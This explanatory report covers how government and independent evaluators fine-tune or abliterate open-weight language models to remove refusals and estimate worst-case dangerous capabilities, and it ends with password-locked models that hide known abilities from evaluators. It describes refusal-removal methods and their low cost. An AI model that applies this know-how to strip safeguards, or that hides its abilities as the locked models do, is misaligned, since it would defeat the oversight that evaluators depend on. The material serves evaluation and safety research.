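# Fine-tuning AI models to estimate their worst-case capabilities: what government evaluators can learn from holding the weights

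## Model weights, fine-tuning and government evaluators

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further. Government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, test AI models for dangerous capabilities, for example in biology and cyberattacks. They can do much of this without the weights, by giving the model questions and tasks and grading its replies. An evaluator who holds the weights can also alter the model, as an attacker might, and then measure what the altered model can do.

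### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent its knowledge, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, and users can reach it only through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Anyone may download, run, inspect and fine-tune an open-weight model.

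*Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, also distinguishes the model from the system around it, which includes the user interface and the safety filters. The filters, which scan requests and answers, are separate software, so someone running only the weights can leave them out. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. The main one is refusal, a trained habit of declining certain requests. To get past it, the holder has to change the model or find a way round its training.

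Keeping weights closed also lets a developer reverse a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. The company could stop offering the file, but copies already downloaded would still work.

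### What fine-tuning changes

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict the text in a collection of trillions of words and word fragments. For each batch of text, the training software works out what small change to each weight would improve the predictions and makes those changes. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage.

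Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. It adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training, but because those weights already encode a great deal, a modest amount of data can change the model's behaviour considerably. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach it to refuse some requests, and anyone who later obtains the weights can use it to undo those changes.

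In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies requests paired with example answers. If *x* is a request, *y* its example answer and *w* the model's weights, training adjusts *w* to raise log *p*<sub>w</sub>(*y* | *x*), the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The model learns to imitate the example answers, so someone must already have them.

Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of the answers. The trainer supplies tasks *x* and a scoring rule *r*, the model produces attempts *y*, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*). The trainer does not need to know how to solve the tasks, as long as a person or a program can recognise a good result. Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters by exploiting weaknesses in a practice computer system, suit this method well because a short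 script can check whether the string is right.

Several research groups have removed refusals from open-weight models with supervised fine-tuning alone. But when Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible at cybersecurity tasks, they found supervised fine-tuning minimally effective and relied on reinforcement learning instead (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They describe their trial of supervised fine-tuning as brief, and the model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so the comparison may not carry over to other models.

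### Refusal and inability

A test that counts correct answers gives a refusal the same mark as a wrong answer. Wallace and colleagues encountered this problem with Gryphon Free Response, a set of biology questions that call for long written answers. The version of gpt-oss that kept its safety training scored 0.0 because it declined to answer. After further training, the model scored above the human expert baseline.

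In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien states that refusal training suppresses unsafe knowledge but leaves it in the weights. An ability that is present in the weights but that the model does not normally show is called a latent capability.

Some low scores reflect a real lack of ability. The safety-trained model refused at a substantial rate on only one of OpenAI's four in-house biology tests, Gryphon Free Response; most of the tests ask about matters that are harmless in themselves. Even after training aimed at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, gpt-oss still fell short of the experts at that task. Where scores rose, Wallace and colleagues attributed the gain partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater ability in biology. A single before-and-after comparison cannot separate these two effects.

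Evaluators use the term capability elicitation for any effort to make a model show the most it can do on a task. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the staff list five means of doing so:

- careful wording of the prompt;
- choice of settings, such as how much randomness goes into the model's output;
- fine-tuning;
- ways round the model's safeguards;
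- scaffolding, meaning software around the model that gives it tools or lets it work in repeated steps.

The institute added that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim results close to the best a well-motivated actor could achieve. Elicitation can also overestimate what a model can do. If the tasks used to improve the model reappear in the test, the score will be too high, so the institute keeps the two sets separate.

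Testing the released version is therefore a limited way to assess a model whose weights are in an attacker's hands. An attacker who can reach a closed model only through its developer's servers faces roughly the product the evaluator tested, including its filters and refusals. An attacker with the weights can run the model without filters, train away the refusals, and train it further for the task itself. Developers of open-weight models have nonetheless tended to estimate harm by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe prompts, which Wallace and colleagues call a key flaw because it measures only the released version. A capability score from that version is still useful as a lower bound, since the attacker can get at least that much, but the refusal rate reveals very little about what the attacker could do.

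### Worst-case capability and the attacker's budget

Worst-case capability is the highest performance that an attacker with a stated budget could get from the weights. The budget covers compute, data, skill and time. In symbols, if *w* stands for the weights, *S* for the score on some task, and *M*(*B*) for all the modifications and ways of using the model that budget *B* allows, then the worst case is

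*C*(*B*) = max *S*(*m*(*w*)), taken over every *m* in *M*(*B*).

A worst-case estimate has to specify the attacker's budget. An attacker with unlimited resources could train a new model from scratch, so the worst case would be the same whether or not the developer had released anything. Casper and colleagues similarly point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so safeguards can at most make this sufficiently difficult.

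Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker, either a person or a group, who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect data in the harmful field, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time. The attacker cannot build a model at the level of gpt-oss from scratch. This demanding standard leaves out the thousands of less able people who might also download the weights.

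Compute may be the least important part of a budget. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They were referring to experiments such as *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on filtered text. Those models had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open-weight models, so fine-tuning a frontier model would cost more. New methods keep lowering the cost, however. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand modification, mentions two. LoRA trains a small set of additional numbers in place of the full weights, and abliteration removes refusals by editing the weights directly instead of training on new examples. Data may be harder to obtain. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether finding training data limits attackers, while Wallace and colleagues thought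 that some of their own biology datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have.

No evaluator can compute the maximum in the definition. A standard fine-tuning attack alone has a great many variants, and there are other ways to modify a model, such as merging it with another or removing some of its weights. Casper and colleagues consider an exhaustive search prohibitively expensive. A published "worst case" is therefore the best result one team got with the methods it tried, and a cleverer attacker on the same budget might do better.

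Evaluators can't judge harm from a high score alone. They also need some idea of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other tools they have, such as an internet search.

### Released weights and stolen weights

An attacker can get a model's weights because the developer published them or someone stole them. The likely attackers differ between these two cases, and so does the budget an evaluator should assume they have.

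Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can be the attacker. Many attackers will have little skill, but they can use models that other people have already modified. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated". Many of these results are presumably variants of the same few models, but they show that one capable person's work quickly becomes available to everybody else. An evaluator who assumes that a novice must start from the original release is likely to underestimate what the novice can get. Modified models have already been used to do serious harm. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

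Some open-weight models are also close to the frontier. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The institute cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July arguing that open weights help people find and fix vulnerabilities and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers.

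Closed-weight models are in the same position if their weights are stolen. Weights are an unusually convenient target because a thief can take them as a single digital object. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with a laboratory's know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An earlier RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues dealt with securing the weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote that report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the summary, the report identifies 38 distinct lines of attack and considers thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals after money to well-funded nation-state operations. It also defines five levels of security for developers.

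The better a developer guards its weights, the more capable a thief has to be to get them. For a well-protected model, the evaluator should therefore assume fewer attackers with larger budgets, at least until one of them publishes the weights and the risk becomes the same as for an open release. If the thief is a state, it may already have strong models of its own, in which case the theft adds only what the stolen model can do beyond those. The test also informs different decisions, since it helps the developer of an open model decide whether to release the weights and the developer of a closed model decide how much security they need.

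Some customers can fine-tune a closed model without holding its weights, through an API that trains the model on the developer's servers. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) treats such models, along with open and leaked ones, as candidates for tests that modify the model.

### What evaluators try to find out

An evaluator with the weights first tests whether the model will comply after training to remove its refusals. The evaluator measures the share of unsafe requests the model still refuses and checks that the training hasn't damaged its general abilities.

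Compliance alone is weak evidence of danger, since a model may answer every question but get the answers wrong. The evaluator therefore also tests what the model knows or can do, by scoring it on hazardous subjects or realistic tasks once it no longer refuses. A model whose developer kept dangerous material out of pretraining might comply completely and still be of little help.

Tamper resistance is the amount of effort a safeguard withstands before it fails. Researchers can measure it in units such as training steps, training examples or dollars, but they have not agreed on a standard one. Casper and colleagues give this as one reason why results from different studies are hard to compare.

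### UK AISI, CAISI and the case for full access

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in areas relevant to national security and public safety. It tests some models before release, under arrangements with the developers, and others afterwards.

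The American body, which also began as an AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models. NIST records an evaluation of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and in July CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another open-weight model. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial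 Intelligence", as described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends full-access audits, in which the auditor has the whole model and can modify it. The institute argues that tests limited to sending inputs and reading outputs are useful but cannot assess risks that arise from changes to the model, and that such changes are to be expected when the weights are open. It therefore calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". It considers these audits, for measuring risk, and careful selection of training data, for reducing it, among the most important measures it reviewed.

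The institute describes its ratings as the best guesses of its technical staff, and the post contains no experiment comparing audits with and without the weights. The gpt-oss result on Gryphon Free Response is better evidence for the central claim, because a test of only the released version would have produced a score of zero. But that result does not show that an outside auditor must hold the weights, because a developer can prepare a helpful-only version, which does not refuse requests. In 2024, UK AISI itself asked developers of frontier models for such versions and for access to a fine-tuning API.

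For open-weight models, the timing of a government's tests matters more than permission to run them. Once the weights are public, a government can download them and run any tests it likes, but nobody can then recall the model. An audit can affect the release decision only if it happens beforehand. Casper and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running its own adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They worry that without common tests of this kind, evaluators will miss real uplift and developers will have a reason to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary evaluations.

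## Removing refusals and what it reveals

Removing refusals is one of the simplest changes an evaluator can make to a model. The evaluator can use abliteration or anti-refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on examples of answering requests it would normally decline. The evaluator then runs the same tests on the altered and released versions and compares the results.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

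After pretraining, developers use a much smaller amount of training to make the model refuse harmful requests. A model can refuse whether or not it has the relevant knowledge, so this training creates no pressure to remove that knowledge from the weights. Another small round of training, on answers instead of refusals, can therefore undo the refusals.

Removing refusals takes very little training. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed them from Llama-3 models with 51 examples. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1%, using a single graphics card and less than $200.

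Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Research that Dombrowski and colleagues cite found that this can happen when the training data is harmless. A business that adapts an open-weight model to its own work may therefore end up with a model that refuses less than it intended, and may publish it.

As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in the models they studied depended on a single direction in that space. Abliteration edits a model so that it can't use this direction. This removes most refusals, and most of the model's abilities survive because all the other directions remain available. However, Hadley warns that abliterating the largest models is uncertain and in many cases makes them perform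 worse.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured this loss of capability with 100 harmless trivia questions, using another AI model to rate the answers. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliterated models answered about as well as the originals. But 100 trivia questions are a light test and might miss damage that matters in a long task, where small errors accumulate.

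The supply of ready-made models without refusals is growing, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an academic study of 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face.

### The safety gap

Hadley, who directs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes what a model is able to do from what it is willing to do. Ability limits how much harm the model could assist, and willingness determines how much of that ability a user gets. Removing refusals mainly changes willingness. Dombrowski and colleagues at the non-profit research group FAR.AI built their toolkit to measure ability and willingness separately and then combine them.

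Dombrowski and colleagues call the combined quantity effective dangerous capability, meaning the model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The direct way to measure it would be to give the model realistic dangerous requests and have experts check the answers. They knew of no benchmark that did this and thought publishing one could itself be a security risk, so they used two safer tests.

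The toolkit measures ability with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons but are generally harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also scores whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, rather than what the model writes, so even a model about to refuse gets a score for what it knows.

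The willingness test has 1,111 openly harmful questions: 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Another AI model classifies each response as compliant or not. The set has no answer key, so a compliant response counts even if it is wrong.

If *a* is the accuracy on the first test and *c* the rate of compliance on the second, the estimate of effective dangerous capability is

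*E* = *a* × *c*.

The safety gap is *E* after removal minus *E* before it. For example, a hypothetical model might get 75% of the knowledge questions right and comply with 4% of harmful requests, so its *E* as released is 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03. If removal lowers its accuracy to 72% and raises its compliance to 96%, *E* becomes 0.72 × 0.96 = 0.69, which makes the model 23 times as dangerous by this measure even though it knows slightly less. The safety gap is 0.66.

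Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to five Llama-3 models from Meta, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 72 billion. On biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. Removing refusals raised compliance to as much as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed at any model size, which is good evidence that Meta's safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

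The safety gap grew with model size in both families. Before removal, compliance is close to zero, so the product of compliance and accuracy is close to zero however accurate the model is. After removal, compliance is close to one, so the product is nearly equal to accuracy, which is higher in larger models. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% in the one with 405 billion. With compliance at 95% in both models, the scores would be 0.52 and 0.81.

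An evaluator who tested only the released models would have missed this growth. Those models scored below 0.05 at almost every size, because the larger ones had more knowledge but also refused more reliably. The exception was Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which complied much more often than related models even when unmodified.

Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones in the test. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if it is less accurate on the dangerous ones, they will have overestimated the danger. Guessing also inflates the score. With four options, a model that guesses at random will get about 25% right, so if it complies with every request it will score about 0.25. A simple correction for guessing turns the accuracies of 55% and 85% into 40% and 80%, which widens the gap between the small model and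 the large one from 30 to 40 percentage points.

The experiments also covered only two families of models, whose developers had used fairly ordinary safety training. Dombrowski and colleagues had to use a compressed version of the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters, and could only fine-tune it because their setup couldn't abliterate it. The figure for that model is less certain than the others, but the general pattern doesn't depend on it.

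### Results on newer models

Research from 2026 suggests that refusals are still easy to remove from much stronger models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview with RAND that her team had recently tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. They found that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing the safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra thinks many capable actors could do it, though she gave no refusal rates or prices. In August, University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reported that researchers there and at FAR.AI could defeat the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

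Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., September 2026) examines an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had released the month before. After abliteration, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, reports in *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* that the refusal rate before abliteration was over 90% and that the team had never used the method before.

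The altered model's refusal rate depended on the set of requests. A Japanese trade report, ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, gives rates of about 3%, 2% and 12% on three standard collections of harmful requests. Their average is about 6%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from.

ITmedia reports that the altered model did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and scored only a few per cent lower on some of the cyber tests. This is stronger evidence that removing refusals leaves capabilities largely intact than the earlier study's trivia results, because these tests are closer to the work an attacker would want done.

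Fasano and colleagues used about 2,200 GPU hours, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Tom's Hardware attributes this figure to the Flash version and argues that running the full model would be the greater obstacle. It estimates that an attacker renting eight high-end processors would pay $8,422 and wait eleven and a half days to generate 100 million tokens (word fragments). That estimate assumes the processors produce one stream of text at a time. They can usually serve many requests at once, so the real cost per token could be much lower.

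How much the lost refusals matter depends on what GLM-5.3 can do. In ExploitBench, models try to turn known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users because of its hacking ability. In an internal Anthropic test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control of a program's execution in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both differences could be due to chance. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0%, according to Tom's Hardware, so few open-weight models had this ability.

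Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells access to closed models. Tom's Hardware points out that such companies are losing customers to cheaper open-weight models that are almost as capable. Anthropic was also campaigning for regulation and considering a stock market listing at the time.

Other evaluators support part of what Anthropic reported. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity released so far, but estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Z.ai's own results show a wider gap than Anthropic's. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench and the newer Claude Mythos 5 at 78.0%. Z.ai must have scored the test differently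 from Anthropic, which reported a 12% rate of complete exploits. Still, whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos evidently depends on the version of Mythos.

In Anthropic's comparison of safeguards, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. ITmedia reports that the 100% result came from the abliterated version of GLM-5.3. Outsiders can't abliterate Claude because they don't have its weights. The comparison therefore shows an advantage of keeping weights closed, but it isn't evidence that Claude's refusals would survive the same edit if someone stole the weights.

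### A model that hardly refuses

Removing refusals reveals little about a model that rarely refuses. In October 2026 the security company Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated cyberattacks, each of which required several dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. It got this result without altering the weights, and abliteration would have had no refusals to remove in these tests.

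The safety gap can be misleading in such a case. Another invented model complies with 98% of harmful requests as released and gets 75% of the knowledge questions right. Its score is 0.74 before removal and will be about 0.74 afterwards, so the gap is close to zero. A model whose safeguards nobody could remove would also have a gap close to zero. A small gap is reassuring only if the score after removal is low, so an evaluator needs to report both scores as well as the gap.

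GLM-5.3 also shows how much refusal varies with the request. The released model refused over 90% of requests in Anthropic's tests but none in Irregular's, probably because the tasks were different. Dombrowski and colleagues observe that existing collections of harmful requests, including one that Anthropic used, tend to concentrate on common criminal activities. Irregular's tasks were exercises in a simulated network, which a model may have trouble distinguishing from a legitimate security test.

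Refusal rates also depend on how requests are worded and what they are about. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism ran a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, grading nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Hadley reports that compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of a request changed from causing harm to doing research and the technical content stayed the same. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations. A single refusal rate averages over these differences, so a developer or evaluator can raise or lower it considerably by choosing different questions.

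GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was just as compliant on some tasks. CAISI (2026) found in July that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave the model offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test. An outside evaluator could therefore test GLM-5.2 on these tasks without modifying it, but would need a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 to measure its capabilities on them.

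Removing refusals is much more informative for some models than for others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 open and closed models on biology questions that they should refuse to answer for the general public. Before any tampering, the refusal rates of the most and least cautious models differed by more than 90 percentage points. Removing refusals will reveal the most about the more cautious models.

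### A model that complies but answers wrongly

A model trained without text about hazardous biology, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, may comply with every request but contain very little knowledge of the subject. For example, using invented figures, such a model might comply with 96% of harmful requests but answer only 27% of the knowledge questions correctly, barely better than guessing. Its score would be 0.27 × 0.96 = 0.26, almost all of it from guessing. Someone who looked only at compliance would rank it with the most dangerous models, though it would be almost useless to an attacker.

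Hadley likewise writes that a response of "confident nonsense" provides no uplift. To measure uplift, his team ran web searches equivalent to the benchmark's requests and compared what a competent person would have found with what the models wrote.

Two of the 27 models in the pilot were versions that other people had stripped of safety training. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. These figures measure willingness to answer, which is weak evidence of how useful the answers were. Across all the models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and about a third gave real help beyond an ordinary search. Assuming none of the refusals gave such help, roughly a quarter of the remaining responses were no more helpful than a search. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information,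 but only nine gave answers that the graders found both accurate and usable.

The pilot was small, covering 26 of the 152 types of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had identified. Each model had one chance to answer each request, with no follow-up, so Hadley treats the results as lower bounds. This is reasonable for willingness to answer, since a user who keeps trying will get past some refusals. It is less clearly reasonable for accuracy, because a model with its refusals removed might not correct a wrong answer on a second try.

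Correct answers can be misleading too. In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the testers had deliberately inserted into open-source code, much of which the model had seen during training. Irregular reviewed a set of successful attempts and found that code reconstructed from memory had contributed to about 80% of them. Sometimes the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. A model that recognises the original code can find the change by comparison, but it can't do this with software it has never seen, so its accuracy after refusals are removed may overstate its ability.

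### What a low refusal rate does not show

A low refusal rate doesn't show that a model can do harm. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 cyber scenarios but completed only three. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment, according to The Straits Times. The results differ mainly because GPT-6 Astra is more capable.

It also doesn't show that the developer was careless. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary safety training makes models refuse many legitimate questions from soldiers, especially about violence, terrorism and military technology. They want to eliminate refusals so that the models are useful to soldiers. SecureBio's test accounts for this problem by including 144 harmless biology questions that every model should answer,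 so a model can't score well just by refusing everything.

The rate also depends on what the grader counts as a refusal. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, 15% of responses began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content. A grader who read only the first sentence would have put refusals at 72% instead of 57%. After an attempt to remove refusals, the same mistake could lead an evaluator to think some safeguards had survived when they hadn't.

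Even a refusal rate close to zero doesn't establish the worst case, since an attacker can then train the model for a particular task. OpenAI therefore used its anti-refusal version of gpt-oss in 2025 as part of a larger attempt to find the model's limits. Some refusals may also remain, as they did in 14% of cases for GLM-5.3-Flash. If these are concentrated in the most dangerous subjects, where evaluators most need accurate results, the altered model will still score too low on them.

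Finally, an accurate answer from a model that no longer refuses is only part of what an attacker needs. In biology, Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She thinks it is very hard to test how much a model would help across all these steps.

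## Telling recovered capability from newly taught capability

If a model's score on a test rises from 40% to 70% after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out a capability already latent in the weights, or taught the model something it didn't know. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can produce identical results before training, and that accuracy can improve with more training data in both cases.

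Part of the gain may also come from learning the format of the test, such as replying with a single letter. A model that could already work out the answers will score higher once it gives them in the right form.

### When the difference matters

An evaluator needs to know where a gain came from to judge earlier tests. If fine-tuning brought out a latent capability, the earlier test underestimated the model, and the same method has probably underestimated other models too. A latent capability is a concern even when the weights are closed, because a user might find a prompt that has the same effect as the training. If fine-tuning taught the capability, the earlier test may have been right about the model before fine-tuning, and only people who can train the model will get the higher score.

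The answer also affects how developers should test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common elicitation methods: prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning a model for the particular dangerous task. Prompting is convenient because a developer can use the same helpful-only model to evaluate many capabilities. But if fine-tuning keeps bringing out abilities that prompting missed, the developer can't rely on prompting.

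Where a capability came from makes no difference to an attacker who holds the weights, so the worst case *C*(*B*) includes both what the attacker can uncover and what they can teach the model. An evaluator who only wants to estimate the worst case can report the higher score without explaining it.

The origin of a capability does affect how large the budget has to be. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, since this can take very little data and computing. Teaching a new capability requires supplying the missing information, which makes the barrier higher and easier to predict. A well-funded laboratory might get the same score from a model that lacks dangerous knowledge as from one in which that knowledge is latent, while a novice would get much more from the second model.

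### Hiding a known ability behind a password

Evaluators can't check whether fine-tuning has brought out all of an ordinary model's abilities, because nobody knows in advance everything that its weights contain. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding known abilities in models. They trained the models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. They measured the hidden ability by supplying the password, then fine-tuned the model without the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

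Their definitions separate exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For a model that has to translate French words into English, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary is not. It is difficult to prove that a model does not possess a capability, since there may be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

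To lock a model, Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on problems paired with two kinds of answer. If *x* is a problem and *k* the password, the training examples were

(*k* + *x*, a strong model's answer) and (*x*, a weak model's answer).

The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the problems with weak answers had a different phrase in its place, so the model had to learn to respond to this particular phrase.

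They did this for four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in some code, and answering MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. For every task except MMLU, the weak answers came from a model with 1 billion parameters.

A few good demonstrations were usually enough to undo the lock. On tasks that needed long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. One sample program can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out a skill the model already had. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier for the model to memorise.

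Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others. This transfer mostly held even when each subject had its own password, though it was less consistent across the subjects in MMLU, and the locks with several passwords were weaker to begin with. An evaluator with example answers for only part of a dangerous subject may still be able to recover the model's capability in the rest.

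### Where elicitation failed

Fine-tuning worked much less well when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below their hidden level, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. An evaluator in that position can't easily distinguish a model that has reached its limit from one that has learned to imitate a mediocre example. The problem will get worse if models become better at a task than the people who write the demonstrations.

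Good demonstrations did not always work either. When the task was explaining mistakes in code, models trained on the reference explanations never regained their hidden level of skill. That skill had come from a form of reinforcement learning, which produced better results than imitating the reference explanations could. Demonstrations from the strong model itself closed the gap, but an evaluator studying an unfamiliar model would not have those demonstrations.

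Reinforcement learning avoids the need for demonstrations. In one version of the experiment, the locked model produced 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on 64 of the best from each round. This required 32,000 attempts in total, compared with the handful of demonstrations that had been enough before. The training restored most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining mistakes, provided the locked model's visible performance was good enough to start from.

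Reinforcement learning did much worse in mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model that could hardly solve any of the problems, so there were few correct attempts to reward. For example, if one attempt in ten were correct, 640 attempts would contain about 64 correct ones, but if only one in 10,000 were correct, all 32,000 attempts would contain about three. If reinforcement learning fails to elicit a capability, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it, especially when the model starts from a very low score. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training the model on some mediocre demonstrations first often helped, because it gave the model a better starting point.

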